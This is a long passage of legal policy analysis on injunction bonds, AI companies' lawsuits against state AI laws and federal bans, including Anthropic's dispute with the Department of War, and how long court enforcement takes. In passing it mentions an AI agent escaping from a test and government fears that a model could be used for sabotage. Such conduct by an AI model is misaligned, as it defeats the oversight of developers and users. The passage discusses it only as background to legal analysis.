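Judges who require little or no bond rely on the word "proper". They do this when they think the order won't harm the defendant, and also when a person or nonprofit sues a government. The results are hard to reconcile. *DOJ Seeking Steep Costs To Make Challengers Think Twice* (Overley, 2025) describes two groups of retirees who sued in the 1990s over cuts to their benefits. One group had to post a $250 bond and the other $7 million, the amount the company stood to pay out each year while the order lasted.

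A supporter of stricter bonds, writing for Fox News, traces the practice of waiving them to two sentences in an opinion from the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The criticism has some force, since the rule's phrase "only if" doesn't sound optional. But the rule lets the judge set the amount, so a one-dollar bond technically complies.

### Why recovery usually stops at the bond

The bond amount matters because a party injured by a mistaken injunction cannot sue for damages if there was no bond, according to a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *W.R. Grace & Co. v. Local Union 759* (1983). The Ninth Circuit had already called this a "well-settled rule" in *Buddy Systems Inc v. Exer-Genie Inc*. An older Supreme Court case makes an exception for plaintiffs who acted maliciously.

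If there is a bond, it usually caps what the defendant can recover. Suppose a judge sets a bond of $1 million, the order costs an AI developer $300 million, and the developer wins at trial. The developer can collect $1 million and loses the other $299 million.

The developer should normally get the full $1 million, though. In another 1983 case, a valve maker used an injunction to hold up a plumbing project at an Illinois prison but later lost the injunction. A federal appeals court held that the state was presumptively entitled to its damages from the bond, and that the valve maker's good faith was not enough to avoid paying, according to LexPlug's *Coyne-Delany Co. v. Capital Development Board*.

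### Bonds in technology cases

In June 2012, Judge Lucy Koh of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California stopped Samsung from selling its Galaxy Tab 10.1 in the United States because she thought it probably infringed Apple's tablet design patent. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2012) took effect only when Apple posted a $2.6 million bond, which both companies accepted as enough. Koh gave the bond as one reason to grant the ban, since it would protect Samsung if she was wrong.

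In August a jury found that the tablet did not infringe the patent. Two days later Samsung asked Koh to lift the ban and keep the bond, but she had no power to lift the ban while Samsung's own appeal was pending. The ban ended on 1 October, more than five weeks after the verdict. In June 2014 Samsung put its loss at just over $2 million (Davis, 2014, *Samsung Wants Apple To Pay $2M For Dissolved Injunction*), but it dropped the claim two months later (Gurrieri, 2014, *Samsung Drops Bid For $2M Apple Bond Payment*). The claim was close to the amount Samsung had accepted in 2012, which suggests that a judge can set a realistic bond when both sides know the product's sales.

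That summer, Apple posted a much larger bond, about $95.6 million, for a ban on Samsung's Galaxy Nexus phone. An appeals court suspended the ban within weeks and later reversed it. Samsung then agreed that Apple could have all the money back, as the court's *Order Releasing Bond* (2014) records. Samsung had presumably lost few sales before the suspension.

Defendants sometimes collect on the bond. In 1990 Nintendo won an order that stopped Lewis Galoob Toys from selling the Game Genie, a device that let players alter Nintendo's games. An appeals court upheld the order, but Galoob won at trial and received the whole $15 million bond. Judge Koh cited the case in September 2012, in *Apple Inc. v. Samsung Electronics Co. Ltd. et al* (2012), to show that a defendant can be "wrongfully enjoined" even if the judge was right to issue the early order on the evidence available.

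The largest bond was in Germany, where the chipmaker Qualcomm (2019) posted €1.34 billion in January 2019 to enforce a ban on some iPhones while Apple appealed. According to Fortune (2019), the money would compensate Apple for lost sales if it won the appeal. The companies settled all their lawsuits that April. German law protects defendants better than American law does, because a plaintiff who enforces a judgment before it is final must pay the full loss if a higher court overturns it, even if the loss exceeds the bond.

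In 2026, Amazon sought an order to keep Perplexity's shopping agents out of customers' accounts. Perplexity asked for a $1 billion bond based on its market valuation, but Judge Chesney required none. According to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026), she reasoned that the order did not threaten the whole company and that she had too little information to estimate the financial loss from losing access to those accounts. Perplexity therefore had no bond to collect from when it won its appeal, though its loss was probably small because the order never took effect. Another AI company in Perplexity's position would do better to bring sales figures for the product at issue.

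### What Florida and California require

Florida's rule on temporary injunctions requires private plaintiffs to post a bond, but when the state sues, the judge may require or waive one after considering the public interest. Uthmeier might therefore get his order against OpenAI without posting a bond. Florida's Supreme Court generally limits recovery to the amount of the bond, so without one OpenAI could win the case and recover nothing for the delay.

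A private plaintiff in Florida needs no bond for an order issued solely to prevent physical injury or abuse of a person. A mother whose son had talked to a chatbot about suicide might qualify for this exemption. If a nonprofit asked a court to halt future models, the company would probably dispute the exemption, because that order would do much more than protect identifiable people.

California is stricter with private plaintiffs. Under its civil procedure code, a judge who grants a preliminary injunction must require a guarantee to pay the defendant's damages, up to an amount the judge sets. State and local governments are exempt. A judge can excuse a plaintiff who is too poor to pay and cannot find a guarantor, but a national organization such as Public Citizen would struggle to meet that test. In *ABBA Rubber v. Seaquist* (1991), a California appeals court rejected a $1,000 bond as too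 small because the estimate of damages had to include the defendant's likely lost profits and the legal cost of fighting the order.

The four nonprofits suing in San Francisco could therefore have to post a large bond if they asked for a halt before trial. They could avoid it only by waiting for a final judgment.

### The attempt to tighten the rule in 2025

On 6 March 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum titled *Ensuring the Enforcement of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(c)*. It tells agencies to ask for a bond equal to the potential loss whenever someone seeks an early order that would cost the government money, except in extraordinary circumstances. Agencies must also argue that a plaintiff who posts no bond cannot have the order. Trump's stated aims were to protect taxpayers and deter "frivolous" suits.

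Because it could not bind judges, the memorandum had "no meaningful effect", according to the Campaign Legal Center (2025), a nonprofit that opposed the House's later proposal. House Republicans then tried to change the law through section 70302 of their budget bill. The first draft would have barred courts from using "appropriated funds" to enforce a contempt citation if the injunction or restraining order had been issued without security. That left room to argue that a court could pay for enforcement some other way. The House removed the reference to funds, so that the section began "No court of the United States may enforce a contempt citation", and passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May.

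The text was not limited to orders against the government, and it applied to orders issued "prior to, on, or subsequent to" its enactment. The damage it could have done depended on how judges read the words "if no security was given". The Congressional Research Service thought those words might cover only orders that had needed a bond. A broader reading would also have covered permanent injunctions and orders won by the federal government, neither of which generally needs a bond.

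On the broader reading, Congress would have made many existing orders against technology companies unenforceable through contempt. Three weeks before the House vote, Judge Gonzalez Rogers had held Apple in contempt for violating a permanent injunction. Apple could have argued that she could no longer enforce that ruling. Meta could have made the same argument about Facebook's 2020 privacy order, and so could an AI developer that stopped testing its models despite a permanent order to do so.

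For new orders, judges could have worked around the text by setting a bond of one dollar. For old ones, the winning side could have asked the judge to reissue the order with a bond, though the company might have kept breaking the rules while the judge considered the request. Bloomberg Law's *Budget Bill Injunction Proposal Poses Snag for Bankruptcy Courts* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the judge in the bankruptcy of 23andMe, a DNA testing company, was worried enough to ask whether the company would post a bond for an order it wanted.

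Erwin Chemerinsky, the dean of Berkeley's law school, argued in Just Security that the provision was unconstitutional because courts need the contempt power to do their job. The Congressional Research Service was more cautious, noting that the Supreme Court upheld a limit on contempt in 1924 but warning that some other limits would raise a "more serious question".

Senator Grassley also opposed the House language, according to E&E News' *Reconciliation could stymie lawsuits against Trump*, and Senate Republicans replaced it with section 203. Under the new text, judges could have issued early orders against the federal government only if the plaintiff posted a bond. They could have considered only the government's likely costs in setting the amount, so a one-dollar bond would no longer have been enough in a costly case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Samuel Bray, a law professor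 known for criticizing universal injunctions, thought this version would be more effective than the House bill and avoided its serious constitutional problems.

Section 203 did not affect orders against companies, but it could have hurt states that wanted to protect their AI laws. Suppose a federal agency withheld $500 million from a state because of its AI safety law. The state might have had to post a $500 million bond to get a court order releasing the money before trial. The bond would have tied up as much money as the order released, so the state would have gained little.

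Neither version became law. The Senate removed section 203 after its parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that the section violated the Byrd rule, which limits what can go in a budget bill that needs only a simple majority. The Pelican Institute's *Coalition Stands Against Unjust Bond Requirement in One Big Beautiful Bill Act* shows that some conservatives had objected too. The group pointed to people such as Brandon Trosclair, a grocer who had fought a Biden administration vaccine mandate and could not have afforded a bond in the millions.

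Representative Derek Schmidt introduced a separate bill, the *Wrongful Injunction Accountability Act* (2025), three days before the House passed its budget bill. Schmidt's bill would make plaintiffs pay the federal government for any loss the bond did not cover, even if the judge had required no bond. This would remove the cap on recovery for the government but not for companies. Like the bills on universal injunctions, it will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends.

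| Proposal | Could it affect orders against companies? | If the plaintiff posted no bond |
|---|---|---|
| Section 70302 as introduced | Yes, including past orders | Courts could not spend appropriated funds on enforcing contempt |
| Section 70302 as passed by the House | Yes, including past orders | Courts could not enforce contempt at all |
| Section 203 in the Senate | No | The judge could not issue an early order against the federal government |
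| Wrongful Injunction Accountability Act | No | The plaintiff would owe the federal government's loss if the order proved wrong |

### What judges have done since the memorandum

Overley found in court records that the Justice Department began asking for large bonds within weeks of the memorandum. Some judges had already refused to require them. In February 2025 Adam Abelson, a federal judge in Maryland, set a bond of zero dollars in a case about diversity programs. He wrote that the sum the government appeared to want would "essentially forestall" the plaintiffs' access to the courts, The Dispatch reported.

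Courts have continued to set small bonds. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked a presidential directive that told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) required Anthropic, a company with billions of dollars in revenue, to post $100. According to a passage of her opinion quoted on Hacker News, Lin chose this amount because Anthropic had a strong case and there was no evidence of harm to the government. A request for a large bond is unlikely to succeed without evidence of what the order would cost.

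A plaintiff who posts no bond may find its order harder to defend on appeal. In *Department of Education v. California* (April 2025), the Supreme Court suspended an order that made the government keep paying teacher-training grants. The majority pointed out that the government would probably never get the money back, since no grant recipient had promised to return it and the judge had required no bond. A state or company that can afford a bond may therefore want to offer one.

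### What a bond for a delayed AI model might cost

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, which is about $185 million a day. A bond covering 30 days of that revenue would be about $5.5 billion. But if a judge delayed one new model, Anthropic could keep selling its existing ones. It would lose only the extra sales the new model would have brought, minus the cost of the computing needed to serve them, and it might make some of those sales later.

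Suppose the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, or $18.5 million a day, and serving the extra demand would have cost 40% of the added revenue. The lost profit would be about $11 million a day, or roughly $333 million over 30 days. If the order lasted until a trial 18 months away, the loss would be about $6 billion. Anthropic could argue for more, because customers who left for a competitor might never come back. An order that stopped training would also leave the company paying for computers it could not fully use.

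Few plaintiffs could deposit $333 million with a court. Most would look for a guarantor, usually an insurance company, which might charge 1% or 2% of the bond a year, or $3.3 million to $6.7 million here. A guarantor that has to pay can demand the money back from the plaintiff. Guarantors therefore often also ask for collateral, and a nonprofit might have to put up the full $333 million. In the San Francisco case, each of the five companies could ask for its own bond.

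### The case for real bonds

A bond may make it easier for a plaintiff who can pay to win an order. In Posner's formula, harm to the defendant counts only to the extent that the bond would not cover it. In the earlier example, a plaintiff with a 20% chance of winning wanted a delay that would cost a developer $5 billion, so the harm to the plaintiff had to exceed $20 billion. With a $3 billion bond, the uncovered loss is $2 billion, so the harm to the plaintiff need only exceed $8 billion.

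Bonds also compensate companies for the mistakes judges inevitably make when they decide quickly. Without a bond, a small developer might run out of money before it could prove the order wrong.

In a 2005 article on the economics of preliminary injunctions, Richard Brooks and Warren Schwartz argued that a plaintiff who must pay for a mistaken order has a reason to weigh the other side's losses before asking for one. The plaintiff usually knows more than the judge about the strength of its own case, so its willingness to post a bond is useful evidence of that strength. A bond requirement might also deter a company from seeking an order to delay a rival's model without good grounds.

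A hearing on the bond also makes the defendant estimate its loss in money. A developer that told the judge a delay would ruin it would have to explain its estimate, and would have reason to be careful with it, because a bond that is too low limits what the developer can recover.

### Who a full bond would keep out of court

The incentive argument assumes that the plaintiff would suffer most of the harm it wants to prevent. This is often true when one company sues another. The Campaign Legal Center, which opposed section 70302, accepted that bonds may make sense in trademark disputes between businesses.

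The assumption fails when a nonprofit sues over a danger to the public. In the same example, a 3% chance of a $1 trillion accident was enough to justify the order under Posner's formula. But a nonprofit that posted a full bond would have an 80% chance of owing $5 billion, and nearly all the benefit of the order would go to other people. A sensible board would not take that risk, even if it were certain the order would be good for society.

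Judges could respond by setting bonds according to what the plaintiff can afford, but that leaves most of the developer's loss uncovered. Ofer Grosskopf and Barak Medina, two Israeli law professors, argued in 2009 that a plaintiff who wins a mistaken order should instead give up the profits it made from the order. A competitor that had kept a rival's model off the market would have to hand over its extra earnings, while a nonprofit would usually have no profits to give up. This would discourage companies from misusing early orders without shutting out public-interest groups. However, it would not fully compensate the developer, and a nonprofit with a weak case would risk little by seeking an order.

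If Congress required full bonds in all federal cases but kept the government's exemption, the FTC could still get early orders without posting a bond. Companies such as Amazon could usually afford the bonds. Judges could still order a company to preserve its records, since Rule 65(c) covers only restraining orders and preliminary injunctions. State courts would keep their own rules.

Plaintiffs could also still get small, specific orders if courts required full bonds. Had Jane Doe needed one in federal court, it would have been small, because keeping one account locked would have cost OpenAI little more than the price of a subscription. The bond grows with the defendant's losses from the order, regardless of the danger to the public. A private group asking a federal judge to delay a leading developer's next model until trial would therefore need the largest bond and would be among the least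 able to pay it.

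## Orders that AI companies win against governments

The leading AI companies also ask for court orders, and they can afford the bonds and lawyers that an early order requires. A company may want a judge to suspend an AI law, or to stop officials from punishing it for keeping a safeguard. Between December 2025 and July 2026, xAI sued over three state AI laws and won no injunction, while Anthropic won one in its suit over the federal government's reaction to the company's limits on military use.

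### xAI's three suits

On 29 December 2025, xAI asked a federal court to block a California law, AB 2013, three days before it was due to take effect. The law requires AI developers to post a summary of their training data that covers 12 topics, such as where the data came from and whether it includes personal information. AB 2013 is mainly a consumer disclosure law, but the case matters for AI safety because several safety laws also require companies to publish information.

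On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to grant xAI a preliminary injunction against California's AI training data disclosure law. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but this fell short of showing that it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that he also criticized the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so companies still have to comply.

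In April 2026 xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, which would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing and loans. The Justice Department joined on xAI's side, arguing that the law pushed companies to discriminate by race and sex and that an exemption for diversity programs openly allowed them to. Colorado's governor had wanted the law rewritten since he signed it.

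On 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved a pause on Colorado's AI Act that xAI, the Justice Department and the state's attorney general had jointly requested. The order shields alleged violations from enforcement if they occur up to 14 days after a ruling on a future injunction motion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The pause was not an injunction, because no judge had decided whether xAI was likely to win. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes a promise not to enforce the law against xAI, though some coverage gave the impression that Colorado had stopped enforcing it against everyone. Colorado later replaced the law. The order gave xAI 28 days after a replacement passed to file a new motion or amend its complaint.

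Minnesota's ban on "nudify" technology is the only one of the three laws aimed directly at serious harm to individuals. Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a restraining order on 31 July, the day before the ban took effect. He refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September, again mainly because xAI had waited so long to sue. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he also found no irreparable harm and thought the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state. xAI appealed the same day, but it risks a penalty of $500,000 for each violation in the meantime.

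Frank did not discuss whether the ban violates the First Amendment. This let him decide quickly, but the validity of Minnesota's law is still uncertain. Judges do not always reject a request for an order because the company delayed. California had passed its training-data law 15 months before xAI sued, and Judge Bernal still ruled on the strength of the company's claims.

### Can a state make a company describe its models?

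The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people to speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI argues that California is forcing it to speak about how it builds Grok. The result may depend on which of three tests the Ninth Circuit applies:

| Test | What the state must show | Who applied or wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it | xAI wants it |
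| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than it reasonably needs to | Judge Bernal applied it |
| *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case | The law requires factual, uncontroversial information, has a reasonable purpose and is not unduly burdensome | California wants it |

California compares the summaries to other factual product disclosures, and its supporters compare them to nutrition labels. xAI replies that rivals could learn which data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. It also argues that the law is too vague and takes its trade secrets without compensation. The state's lawyers say xAI has not identified a secret it would have to reveal. xAI has already posted a summary without apparent harm to its business, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026),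 which describes a brief supporting California.

xAI's trade-secret argument therefore looks weak, but it has a better point about limits. If a state can require 12 topics, it is unclear what would stop it from requiring 50. At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, recounts.

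A broad win for xAI could threaten California's 2025 AI statute, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which require disclosures about advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. If the judges applied strict scrutiny, almost any disclosure law could be at risk. A ruling that AB 2013 is vague or exposes trade secrets would do less damage to other laws. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which backs California in the case, told Transformer that xAI would probably lose, but that the harm would be great if it won.

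The decision would bind federal courts only in the western states, so judges in New York and Illinois could disagree with it. It would also concern a preliminary injunction, so the judges could decide that xAI had not yet shown enough and leave the constitutional question unsettled.

Earlier rulings suggest that courts are more likely to block some safety disclosure requirements than others. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with X against a California law that made platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. That year it also upheld an order blocking a requirement that companies report on the risk of their online services exposing children to harmful material. In both cases the judges objected that the state was asking companies for opinions on controversial subjects.

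In November 2026 the same court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but blocked mandatory reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. By analogy, a duty to report that an AI agent escaped from a test is probably fairly safe from legal challenge, because whether the escape happened is a question of fact. A duty to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk is easier to challenge, because it requires a prediction on which experts disagree. A state could reply that the company is describing its own product, not judging what other people post.

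### The NetChoice cases

The trade association NetChoice has used the First Amendment to challenge many state laws meant to protect children online. These cases are the closest thing to a long record of technology companies asking judges to suspend safety laws. Eight prominent rulings in 2025 split evenly:

| NetChoice won | NetChoice lost |
|---|---|
| Arkansas: judge permanently blocked an age-verification law | Tennessee: judge refused to block an age-verification law |
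| Ohio: judge permanently blocked a parental-consent law | Mississippi: appeals court suspended an order against an age-verification law |
| Georgia: judge temporarily blocked a parental-consent law | Florida: appeals court suspended an order against limits on young teenagers' accounts |
| Louisiana: judge permanently blocked an age-verification law | California: appeals court upheld most of a law on addictive feeds |

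This count is incomplete, and some of the rulings were early ones that a later court could change. Wins in trial courts can be misleading. In both Mississippi and Florida, NetChoice won an injunction but lost its protection on appeal before the case was over. In August 2025, the Supreme Court refused to restore the Mississippi injunction. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional, but that NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms was in its favor.

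Early orders in these cases now generally protect only NetChoice's members. The judge in Mississippi limited the order that way even before *Trump v. CASA*.

Courts have also made it harder to attack a whole law at once. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said a challenger must compare a law's unconstitutional applications with its constitutional ones. Weeks later, Ninth Circuit judges seemed influenced by that decision at a hearing on two California laws, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Signals Mixed Bag for Litigants* (2024). In its 2025 ruling on addictive feeds, the Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice could not challenge the limits on personalized feeds on behalf of its members as a group, because the limits might be constitutional for some companies' feeds but not others.

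Meta and TikTok then sued California in their own names, and Judge Edward Davila denied them preliminary injunctions in August 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). An AI trade association that challenged a testing duty could have the same problem, because a test that is reasonable for one model may not be reasonable for another.

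### Anthropic's limits on military use

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It said Claude could not reliably handle autonomous warfare, and that AI surveillance could collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

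On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without limits. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on 3 March.

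Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes. One case, before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, challenged the wider bans and the designation made under an older procurement law. The other statute, a 2018 supply-chain security law, requires challenges to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed the second case there.

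Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, mainly because she thought the government was probably punishing Anthropic for criticizing the government's position in the press, which the First Amendment forbids (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, a LessWrong post that reproduces her opinion). Three deals worth more than $180 million had also quickly collapsed, and Anthropic's finance chief projected that the company could lose between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. Anthropic could not have recovered that money from the government later.

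The order stopped 17 agencies from carrying out the president's ban and stopped the Department of War from enforcing its own measures. It left out the Executive Office of the President because Anthropic had no evidence that the office had acted on the ban. It also did not require anyone to use Claude, which helps explain the $100 bond. Lin suspended the order for a week so that the government could seek a longer stay. The government appealed on 2 April, and the Ninth Circuit later agreed to its request to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

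On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during an active conflict. Anthropic therefore had an order against one designation while the other stayed in force. The second designation may explain why, as The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reported, the Pentagon's technology chief said after Lin's ruling that the ban still stood. His remark did not necessarily mean that the Pentagon was defying Lin.

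The final rulings conflicted too. On 27 August Lin decided her case for Anthropic on nearly every claim, canceled the designation before her and issued a lasting order. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, and the majority also rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation for speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

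For now, the Department of War can keep Claude out of its systems, including those its contractors build. Other agencies can use Claude, and a contractor can use it for work unrelated to the military.

### The government's case

The government argues that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how to use a lawful weapon or tool, without a supplier having a veto. A restriction that seems sensible during contract talks could cause trouble during an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's policies, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

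The government also argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic and feared "future sabotage" through software changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). This fear is harder to dismiss for AI than for ordinary software because nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority later found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

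Lin reached the opposite conclusion about the evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), finding that Anthropic has no access to Claude once it is running in a national security system. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also noted that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, with one official writing that the two sides were "very close".

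The government's arguments are strongest for the military's own purchases, and Lin agreed that the department could choose another supplier. The arguments are much weaker for a ban that would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website. The government's lawyers also conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

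The D.C. Circuit's ruling could still discourage other companies from keeping safeguards. CCIA, an industry group that had backed Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a supply-chain risk. A developer that tells the Pentagon its model is too unreliable for a certain weapon might now worry about losing more than that one contract. Lin's order doesn't help with this, because it protects only Anthropic.

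### Who gains when orders are harder to get

If early orders were harder for companies to get, states defending AI laws would gain months of enforcement for each suspension they avoided. This would help more in cases like NetChoice's, where trial judges have suspended several laws. States would gain little in cases like xAI's, because judges in California and Minnesota refused to block the laws under the existing rules and Colorado agreed to pause its law.

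Limiting these orders would make it easier for a government to pressure a company into dropping a safeguard. A ban works quickly because customers leave as soon as officials announce it. Without the March injunction, Anthropic would have waited until 27 August for protection, six months after the ban. Anthropic could probably have survived that, but a smaller developer might have dropped its safeguards to save its business.

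The effect of limiting these orders also depends on how lawmakers or judges do it. The ban on universal injunctions helps states against companies that did not sue, but it would not have hurt Anthropic, which asked for protection only for itself. The Senate's failed 2025 bond proposal would have required a bond from Anthropic but would not have affected xAI's suits against states. Anthropic's lawyers would have argued that an order requiring no purchases costs the government almost nothing, while the government told Lin that the order might force it to pay for AI it did not want.

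## How long enforcement takes

Judge Rita Lin issued an order protecting Anthropic 17 days after the company sued the government. After Epic won its injunction against Apple, almost 44 months passed before a judge found that Apple had disobeyed it. AI developers now release models weeks apart, so how useful a court order is depends partly on which of these waits is typical.

| Case | From | To | Time |
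|---|---|---|---|
| Doe v. OpenAI | Complaint, 9 April 2026 | Restraining order, 13 April 2026 | 4 days |
| Anthropic v. Department of War | Complaint, 9 March 2026 | Preliminary injunction, 26 March 2026 | 17 days |
| Anthropic v. Department of War | Complaint, 9 March 2026 | Final judgment, 27 August 2026 | 171 days |
| X.AI v. Ellison | Complaint, 27 July 2026 | Refusal of a preliminary injunction, 4 September 2026 | 39 days |
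| Florida v. OpenAI | Complaint, 1 June 2026 | Emergency motion, 28 September 2026 | 119 days |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Emergency motion, 28 September 2026 | No ruling by 18 November 2026 | at least 51 days |
| Epic v. Apple | Injunction, 10 September 2021 | Contempt finding, 30 April 2025 | almost 44 months |
| United States v. Google (search) | Complaint, 20 October 2020 | Final judgment, 5 December 2025 | about 61 months |

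Doe, Anthropic and xAI got quick answers largely because they asked for an emergency order within two days of suing. Doe's lawyers had emailed OpenAI's lawyers before 10 a.m. on the day she sued, according to Edelson PC. Anthropic filed its motion with its complaint and attached six sworn statements and 27 exhibits. Lin set a video conference with the lawyers for the next afternoon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Judge Frank denied xAI a restraining order two days after the company asked for one, and denied it a preliminary injunction five weeks after that, according to AI Challenge Watch.

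Florida's 119 days are less informative about judges, because the state had not yet asked one for an emergency order.

### Published figures on decision times

As of mid-November, Florida's wait for a ruling was not unusually long. Federal judges take about two months on average to rule on motions for preliminary injunctions, and they deny 63% of them outright, according to Law Street Media's *Report Reveals High Bar for Preliminary Injunctions*. Those figures come from more than 12,000 orders, but the article doesn't give the years they cover.

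Contested motions can take longer. LegalMetric, which sells litigation statistics, found an average of 3.6 months for 152 contested motions in Arizona trademark cases and 4.7 months for 33 motions in Arizona patent cases. These are small samples from one state, and the figures also don't include the years they cover. But a large AI developer would probably contest everything, so these averages may be the better guide.

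Averages also depend on the kinds of cases a court hears. The federal court in Chicago received the most motions for preliminary injunctions over a ten-year period and was among the slowest to decide them. Law Street Media's *Analytics Reveal the Fastest Federal Courts in the Nation* attributes the volume to a surge of trademark suits against overseas online sellers. Those suits have little in common with a dispute over AI safety.

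A plaintiff who fails to get an early order must wait much longer. In the year to 30 September 2025, the median civil case that reached trial took 21.8 months in the Southern District of Florida and 40.3 months in Colorado, according to U.S. Courts' *Table T-3*. Comparable figures for state courts, where Florida and the four nonprofits are suing, are hard to find.

### Moving a case between courts

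A company can move a state case to federal court by filing a notice, without asking permission. The state judge must then stop work on the case until a federal judge sends it back. In Florida's case against OpenAI, the federal court did so about two months after the state asked. Mealey's reported the return on 10 September, 101 days after Florida sued, and the state filed its emergency motion 18 days later.

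Florida could have asked the federal judge for an emergency order in the meantime, but that would have been hard to reconcile with its claim that she had no power over the case. OpenAI may now argue that a state that waited 119 days can't be facing an emergency, an argument that succeeded against xAI in Minnesota. Florida could reply that OpenAI caused much of the delay.

A company usually cannot appeal when a federal judge sends a case back to state court, which limits the delay, but defendants who say they were acting under a federal officer can. Baltimore sued oil companies over climate change in a Maryland court in July 2018, and the companies used that exception to keep arguing about which court should hear the case until April 2023. An AI developer that works for the military could try the same thing, though it would have to connect the lawsuit to that work.

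Companies can also move a case to federal court because they and the plaintiff come from different states. They cannot use that ground against a state government, which is partly why OpenAI had to argue that Florida's complaint raised a federal question. They also generally cannot use it when a defendant is based in the state where the plaintiff sued, so the four nonprofits probably avoided one source of delay by suing in San Francisco.

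### Evidence and experts

In March 2024, Epic asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to enforce her injunction, and she found Apple in contempt more than 13 months later. She heard witnesses in May 2024 and February 2025, and between those hearings the two sides fought over Apple's internal documents. Without those documents, she would not have learned that an Apple executive had lied to her, so a faster ruling might have been worse.

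The Google search case took almost 35 months to reach trial. Judge Mehta took almost 11 months from the start of the trial to rule that Google had broken the law, and another 16 to decide on remedies. In that last stage he heard a second round of witnesses, many of whom testified about generative AI, which had become important since the government sued.

An AI safety case could take even longer if the judge wanted experts to test the model. The developer would first argue about who could have access and what they could publish, since testers might see trade secrets or learn how to misuse the system. A federal judge can appoint a neutral expert, which may shorten the argument between the parties' own experts, but has to find one who knows the field and does not depend on the industry for work.

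A plaintiff can avoid much of this in the first weeks by relying on sworn statements and the defendant's own documents. Anthropic could do so because its dispute was mostly about letters, contract terms and public announcements. A plaintiff trying to prove that an unreleased model is dangerous will rarely have such documents.

### Stays during an appeal

Winning an order does not mean that it takes effect. The company can ask for a stay, and the Supreme Court set out the test in *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the case of a Cameroonian man who wanted to remain in the United States while he challenged his deportation. The court considers four things:

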